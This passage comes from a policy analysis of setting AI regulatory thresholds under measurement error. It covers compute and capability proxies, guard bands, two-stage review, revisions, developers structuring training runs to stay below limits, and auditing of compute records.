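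A developer might split itself into several companies to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that courts could handle this with the tests of common control they already use in banking law, and that with so few companies involved, any attempt would be obvious. They concede that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to small developers. At Clark's 2024 price of $104 million for a model of 10^26 FLOP, a company could train nine in a year and stay under the limit if it spent little on anything else.

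Spending is also a proxy, and it favours efficient developers just as compute does. Regulating companies still requires a definition. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers, and someone would have to decide which developers count as frontier.

### The cases side by side

| Quantity | Main error | Direction | Who knows the true value | When the error comes to light |
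|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, developer's count | Unclear rules on what to include | Either way; low if the developer wants to avoid duties | The developer, once the rules are clear | When a regulator asks for records, if it does |
| Training compute, outside estimate | Guesses about chips, model size and data | Mostly too high for recent secret models | The developer | When the developer chooses to disclose |
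| Benchmark score | Leaked questions, wrong answer keys, small budgets | Leaks raise it; the others usually lower it | Nobody | After an audit, 18 months after release for SWE-bench Verified |
| METR time horizon | Too few hard tasks, errors in task length | Probably too high for the strongest models | Nobody | At the next correction, 11 days later for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Uncertain benchmark difficulty | Either way | Nobody | When Epoch AI refits the index |
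| Pretraining loss | Different texts and tokenizers | Either way between companies | The developer, for its own text | When companies share a test |
| Research spending | Division of shared costs, treatment of chips | Low if the company wants to avoid duties | The company, once the rules are clear | At an audit |
| US GDP growth | Missing surveys and tax records | Either way; no average bias since 1999 | Nobody | On a published schedule, over several years |
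| Greek deficit | Misreporting and poor statistics | Too low | Partly the government | After inspections, up to four years later for 2006 |

Better records would help most with compute and spending, where a true value exists and someone has it, but these are the least direct measures of danger. Capability scores are more direct, though no company or agency has a correct score to disclose. A legislator who switches from compute to capability therefore reduces proxy error but accepts measurement errors that are harder to correct.

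## Designing thresholds that allow for error

Whichever quantity legislators choose, some models will have figures too uncertain to show whether they are above or below the threshold. A law can specify in advance how the regulator should treat these models. The best choice depends mainly on whether it is worse to regulate a model that is below the threshold or to exempt one that is above it.

### Setting the trigger by cost

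Let p be the probability that a model's true value is above the limit. If the regulator acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p and causes the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p and causes the cost of a false negative. On average, acting is cheaper when

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Suppose that missing a model over the limit is nine times as bad as reviewing a developer's records needlessly. The regulator should then review the records once the probability p that a model is over the limit exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Suppose also that the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the regulator has an outside estimate of Epoch AI's best grade, whose random error has a standard deviation s of 0.29 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. A tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations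 above its centre, so p reaches 10 percent when the logarithm of the estimate is 1.28 × 0.29, or 0.37, below 26. The regulator should therefore review the records whenever the estimate is above about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nobody has measured the cost ratio, and nine is only an example. The table gives the trigger for other ratios and other qualities of estimate, with 0.07 standing for a developer's own count that meets the EU's 30 percent margin:

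| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless review | Trigger (FLOP), s = 0.07 | s = 0.29 | s = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Equal | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 9.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 19 times | 7.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

Unless the two mistakes cost the same, a poorer estimate moves the trigger further from the limit.

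The lower trigger leads to more needless reviews but prevents most misses. In the earlier example based on the forecasts for 2028, a regulator that acted only on estimates above the limit would review about ten models needlessly and miss about ten others. With the trigger at 4.2 × 10^25, it would review about 32 needlessly and miss about one. If a miss counts nine times as much as a needless review, the weighted total of errors falls from about 97 to 43.

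All of this assumes that the regulator has no prior information about how much compute models use. Suppose it knows that models cluster around 5 × 10^25, with two thirds of them within a factor of 1.6 of that figure. An estimate far above the cluster is then probably too high. The best guess of a model's true compute is an average of its estimate and the centre of the cluster, taken on the logarithmic scale and weighted by the inverse of each one's variance. Here the centre gets about twice the weight of the estimate, and the trigger rises from 4.2 × 10^25 to about 9.5 × 10^25. If the cluster were centred on 10^26, the trigger would fall to about 2.2 × 10^25, because even a model with a low estimate would have a fair chance of exceeding the threshold.

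Manufacturers learn where their products cluster by measuring some of them very carefully. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to inspection also known as JCGM 106, describes a ball-bearing maker that tests a large sample on a highly accurate machine before relying on a less accurate one for routine inspection. An AI regulator could similarly audit a few randomly chosen developers in depth. The audits would also reveal any bias in outside estimates, which inspectors following the guide should correct before they apply a decision rule. If outside estimates were typically double the true values, the trigger for uncorrected figures would be about 8.5 × 10^25.

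### Guard bands and who carries the doubt

The gap between the legal limit of 10^26 and the trigger of 4.2 × 10^25 is a guard band. Without a guard band, inspectors take each measurement at face value. OIML calls this "shared risk" because either side may suffer from a mistake, and the chance of a mistake approaches 50 percent for measurements very close to the limit. The two sides therefore usually agree on how uncertain a measurement may be. The EU's compute threshold works similarly. The Commission accepts a provider's estimate at face value but wants it to be accurate within 30 percent.

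An inspector who is more worried about passing a bad item than rejecting a good one sets the trigger on the safe side of the limit. By default, the international standard ISO 14253-1 uses a guard band of two standard deviations, which limits the chance that an accepted item is bad to 2.3 percent. Applied to the best outside estimates of compute, the same band would exempt only models with estimates below 2.6 × 10^25. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, whose model may face a review even though it is below the legal limit.

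Such a band leads to some good items being rejected, as in OIML's example of a resistor factory. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. With a narrow guard band, the factory ships 84, of which only one is bad, but seven of the 16 it rejects are good.

Police put the guard band on the other side when they enforce speed limits, because they need clear evidence before they issue a ticket. If a radar's standard uncertainty is 2 percent and the limit is 100 km/h, they can be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding only if the radar shows about 107 km/h or more. The public bears the risk of error, since some drivers who were speeding go unpunished. By the same standard of proof, a regulator with only a good outside estimate could not penalise a developer for exceeding 10^26 until the estimate reached 7.9 × 10^26. With the developer's own records, 1.6 × 10^26 would be enough.

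A single legal limit can have a guard band, or margin for measurement error, on each side. Regulators should be able to request records when a measurement falls in the band below the limit, since complying takes the developer little effort, but they should fine a developer or block a release only when the measurement is beyond the band above it.

Some legislators may also want a margin for proxy error, since nobody knows exactly how much compute makes a model dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a proposal to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far less compute than today's leading models use. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, does not think models at that level are dangerous yet. It chose a low limit because the dangerous level is uncertain and because better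 algorithms will make a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model by the time any agreement takes effect. It concedes that a limit set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. A guard band for measurement error can shrink as records improve, but the margin for proxy error would still be needed even if inspectors counted every operation.

### A cheap test followed by a precise one

Laboratories test farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid, in two stages. Some animals produce it naturally, so the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre rather than zero. In OIML's example, a laboratory treats a sample as suspect if the screening test shows at least 2.37 micrograms per litre, and then runs a confirmation test. The gap between the two figures, called a guard band, favours the farmer even at the screening stage, because it reduces false alarms but lets more samples over the limit go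 undetected. An AI regulator that considers misses worse than false alarms would instead set its screening trigger below the limit and use the second test to clear models flagged by mistake.

Heim and Koessler's filter uses compute to decide which models need capability tests. The version here measures compute at both stages, first with an outside estimate and then with the developer's records. The table assumes that the regulator asks for records when the estimate exceeds 4.2 × 10^25 and applies the law if the count from those records exceeds 10^26. The errors at the two stages are unrelated.

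| True compute (FLOP) | Covered, using only the outside estimate | Asked for records | Covered after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 4% | 30% | Almost 0% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 15% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 37% | 83% | 7% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 61% | 94% | 82% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% | 99% | 99% |

The second stage reduces both kinds of mistake, which moving a single trigger can't do. The main drawback is that developers below the limit often have to produce records. A developer at half the limit would be asked for them more often than not. The second stage doesn't help if the developer's records leave out part of the training, or if the law is unclear about what to count.

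### Entry lines, exit lines and averages

Revisions can move a capability score or a company's revenue back and forth across a threshold. One remedy is to set a higher threshold for starting to apply a rule than for ceasing to apply it. If a law covered models once their METR time horizon reached 12 hours and stopped covering them only when it fell below nine hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have stayed covered after METR's March 2026 correction.

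The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule but uses time instead of a second threshold. Large online platforms come under its strictest rules at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and leave them only after staying below that number for a full year. Such a rule treats like cases differently, because a model that entered at 12 hours and now measures 10 is covered, while a model that has never measured more than 10 is not. A model covered by mistake also stays covered until its measurement falls a long way, so its developer needs a right of appeal.

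Another remedy is averaging. The Federal Reserve generally averages a bank's total assets over four quarters when deciding which rules apply to it. If an AI regulator averaged four outside estimates with unrelated errors, the standard deviation would fall from 0.29 to 0.145, and the trigger could rise from 4.2 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25. But analysts tend to share assumptions, for example about chip utilisation. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.23 and the trigger would rise to just 5.1 × 10^25. Averaging also would not remove a bias that all the estimates share.

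Averaging over time also causes delay. If the longest time horizon doubles every four months, its geometric average over the past six months equals its value three months ago, about 40 percent below the current one. Legislators can probably accept that delay for revenue or research spending, but averaging would be a poor choice for a measure meant to warn of a sudden increase in capability.

### Joining two indicators

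Suppose two tests each flag 10 percent of harmless models and miss 20 percent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. If a rule covers models flagged by either test, it misses 4 percent of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) but covers 19 percent of harmless ones. If it covers only models flagged by both tests, it covers 1 percent of harmless models but misses 36 percent of dangerous ones.

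The effect is smaller when the tests tend to misclassify the same models. Nearly the same models met the compute and cost tests in California's vetoed SB 1047, so requiring both hardly changed which models the bill covered.

Pretraining loss and capability scores complement each other better. If one threshold were set at GPT-4.5's loss and another at 140 points on the ECI scale that Kaplan used, GPT-4.5 would meet the first but miss the second, with a score of 137. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would meet the second, with scores of 142.5 and 149, but their losses are too high to meet the first. A rule that required both thresholds would cover none of these three models, while a rule that required either one would cover all three and still leave out GPT-4o, which scores 127.

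A rule with "or" is also harder to avoid, because a developer has to stay under both thresholds, while with "and" it only has to stay under the easier one. The drawback of "or" is that a single bad indicator can bring harmless models into scope, so each indicator has to be fairly reliable. Anthropic's proposed federal rule uses both words, covering developers with a large training run and either high revenue or high research spending. This protects small companies but would miss a dangerous model from one of them.

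A second indicator could measure something other than capability. Lorica argues that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance, and so does whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. A rule could require more safeguards when AI's share of that work passes a certain level and monitoring hasn't kept up. Each of those quantities would need its own definition and error estimate.

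### Lines tied to the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. They forecast that the yearly number of new models above each threshold would keep rising. They also forecast that a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year (90 percent interval 6 to 35), which would make a regulator's staffing much easier to plan.

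Governments already use thresholds that move in other areas of policy. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of their country's median, so the threshold rises as the median rises.

A frontier-linked threshold cancels any bias that affects all compute estimates equally, but it increases random error because the regulator has to compare two uncertain estimates, one for the model in question and one for the largest run. If each has a standard deviation of 0.29 and their errors are unrelated, the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.41. If a miss is counted as nine times as bad as a review, the guard band has to widen from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.4. Every model's status also depends on the single estimate for the largest run, so using the median of the five largest runs would make the threshold steadier.

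The more serious problem is that a frontier-linked threshold rises even as the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability falls. Suppose the largest runs grow 4.5 times a year and algorithms become six times more efficient, as in the earlier forecasts. After a year, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be at 4.5 × 10^26, but a developer could match the capability of an old 10^26 model with only 1.7 × 10^25. The rule could stop covering a model just because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before. Developers would also find it hard to plan, since somebody else's training run could change their duties.

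Frontier-linked thresholds therefore suit duties about the frontier itself, such as early notice of the most advanced models. For dangers that don't depend on what competitors have built, a regulator needs a fixed capability threshold or a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve. It could also use both and cover any model that crosses either one.

### When a figure changes

A guard band works only if the quantity has a definite true value. OIML limits its method to properties defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value". Under California's law, a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data arguably has two true values, one on each side of the threshold, depending on whether the synthetic data compute counts. A guard band therefore requires a common counting standard first. Casper and colleagues propose that such a standard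 should be hard to game and should not discourage developers from reducing risks. For example, a rule that counted the compute used for safety tests would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less.

The regulator should also archive the evidence for each decision, including the figure it used, the figure's estimated error, the date and the version of the counting standard. The Philadelphia Fed's archive of economic data vintages is a model for this. Such an archive costs little, and after enough revisions it would let researchers test whether the revisions reflect new information or correct earlier measurement errors.

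Updates on fixed dates, like those for American GDP, let developers know when to expect changes. They also leave known mistakes in place until the next date, so the regulator needs an exception for serious mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to change both the value of a threshold and the metric it uses. California's annual review partly provides for this, but the department that conducts it can only recommend changes.

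The hardest question is whether a revised figure should apply retroactively. The US Treasury has a rule for this in its inflation-protected bonds, whose value rises with the consumer price index. If statisticians revise an index figure they have already published, the Treasury keeps using the original, so investors know which number counts even if it later proves slightly wrong. If statisticians stop publishing the index or alter it fundamentally, the Treasury can choose a substitute.

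AI rules could treat revisions similarly but distinguish between their causes:

| Reason for the change | Effect on the past | Effect from now on |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher improves its method or adds data | None | New status from the next scheduled date |
| The regulator changes the line or the counting standard | None | New status after a notice period |
| The developer made an honest mistake | No penalty | New status at once |
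| The developer misreported deliberately or through serious negligence | Penalties for the whole period | New status at once |

The rule in the last row resembles the EU's fines for governments that misreport their deficits. Without it, a developer would gain by reporting a low figure and correcting it later.

An upward revision can bring a model into scope after its release. The model then needs special treatment, because its developer can start reporting incidents and can still test it, but can't meet a duty to test before release. The regulator could instead set a deadline for the missing tests.

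### Stopping just below the line

A developer that plans a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a limit of 10^26 breaks no law. If many developers do this, models just below the limit will be nearly as capable as those just above it, and the difference in duties will be hard to justify. Increasing duties in smaller steps reduces the incentive to stay just below a limit. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it would also require developers to declare runs above 10^22, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, so a developer just below the ban would already be under supervision.

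Developers may also split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. Bank customers in the United States did something similar when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Deliberately breaking up deposits to avoid these reports became so common that Congress made the practice, known as structuring, a crime. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist say the AI equivalent can probably be detected, based on assumptions they consider realistic about what cloud companies can observe. This wouldn't work for developers that own their data centres, because no cloud company can observe their workloads.

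It may not even be clear what counts as gaming a limit on pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues ask how an auditor should treat a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or switches to an unusual tokenizer. Either change can affect the measured loss, but the company may have good technical reasons for making it.

Guard bands can also encourage secrecy. If a regulator acts on outside estimates, a developer could try to keep them low by revealing little. The rule should therefore set a lower trigger for developers that disclose less. If a miss is treated as nine times as bad as a review, the trigger is 8.1 × 10^25 for a developer with audited records, but 1.7 × 10^25 for one whose compute outsiders can estimate only within a factor of ten. A company at 5 × 10^25 could avoid most requests by publishing an audited total.

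### Auditing compute records

Training compute is easier to audit than capability because it leaves physical traces. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, points out that inspectors can examine how many operations a system performs per second, its memory and how its devices connect. To check a training total, an auditor also needs to know what the chips were doing.

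*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland's main reason is that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a way for an AI company to report its compute use. The company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It might publish the totals every two weeks with an estimated error rate, and an independent auditor would check them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen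 at random from those it classified as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

The sample would usually reveal widespread misclassification. If 10 percent of the compute in that category really went to capability research, and readers could recognise it from the descriptions, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent.

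Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure. Nobody has built such a system, and the estimate concerns how a company divides its compute among uses, not the training total of any one model.

An error of 6 percent in a company's total compute would be excellent for most purposes, but it could still hide a large training run. A company with 100,000 H100s could misreport 6,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation, those 6,000 chips would perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, well over the EU's threshold. An auditor of individual models therefore needs to trace large jobs as well as check the company's totals.

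A rule that limits shares of compute also needs a guard band to allow for this error. The blog version of the proposal, by Larsen and Dean (2026), discusses a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, though they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan. If the audited share could be wrong by six percentage points, a company with an audited share of 15 percent might be using 21 percent. To be confident that a company was within the cap, the regulator would have to require an audited share of 9 percent or less.

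Sorting the jobs takes judgement. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they prefer false positives to false negatives, which amounts to choosing a low trigger for p. They reject the definition that is hardest to evade, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because it would leave companies no allowance for safety research. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, since mistakes about those hardly affect the total.

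Physical measurements could help check the logs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether a monitor can compare a company's declared workloads with the electric current its chips draw. The method depends on reference recordings, which may be incomplete or corrupt, and on how often it raises false alarms. In a December 2026 overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, the blogger David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, concluded that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not yet ready to deploy. A domestic regulator can start with less capable tools because it can demand records and question staff under penalty of law.

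Dean and Larsen also worry that executives may deceive the auditor, or that staff may stretch the definitions of categories without outright lying. They recommend that companies publish the figures where false statements are punishable, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in documents that carry stronger liability, such as financial disclosures. Chief executives and boards would then want to check the numbers themselves.

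An audit is also less useful to the public if the company controls what the auditor may publish. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it couldn't publish most of its key evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Auditors of compute should have at least that right. A statement that total compute was above or below the legal threshold would reveal few trade secrets, so the law could forbid companies from redacting it.

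### Does this cost legal certainty?

Developers need to know before training a model whether the law will cover it. A rule that refers to "a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10^26" may seem to make that impossible, and a court might find it hard to apply.

But the regulator can use the probability once to calculate a trigger and publish it as an ordinary number, so developers and judges don't have to work with the probability. Testing laboratories already do something similar. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, includes worked examples in which an item passes only if the probability of wrongly accepting it is no higher than a fixed maximum. OIML likewise defines a decision rule as a documented rule, which inspectors typically establish before measuring.

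The legal limit can also stay where it is. The full duties apply to any developer whose count under the common standard is above 10^26, and to no others. The lower trigger determines only when the regulator may ask to see the count. An outside estimate alone could then never subject a developer to the full duties, and a developer that keeps good records would know as well as it does today whether they apply.

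A bare limit offers less certainty than it appears to. For Llama 3.1 405B, two accepted ways of counting training compute gave results 10 to 25 percent apart, so a developer close to the limit could fall above or below it depending on its method. Advance rulings would reduce this uncertainty. Tax authorities in many countries will tell a company how they would treat a planned transaction, and an AI regulator could do the same for a planned training run. The regulator would need enough expert staff to answer before the developer had to commit chips to the run.

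The objection is stronger for the cost ratio. Whether a miss is three or nineteen times as bad as a needless review is a political judgement, and raising the ratio from three to nineteen lowers the trigger for a good outside estimate from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25. If officials could change the ratio from case to case, developers could not predict when they would have to open their records. The legislature should set the ratio itself or require the regulator to publish one and keep it until the next scheduled review.
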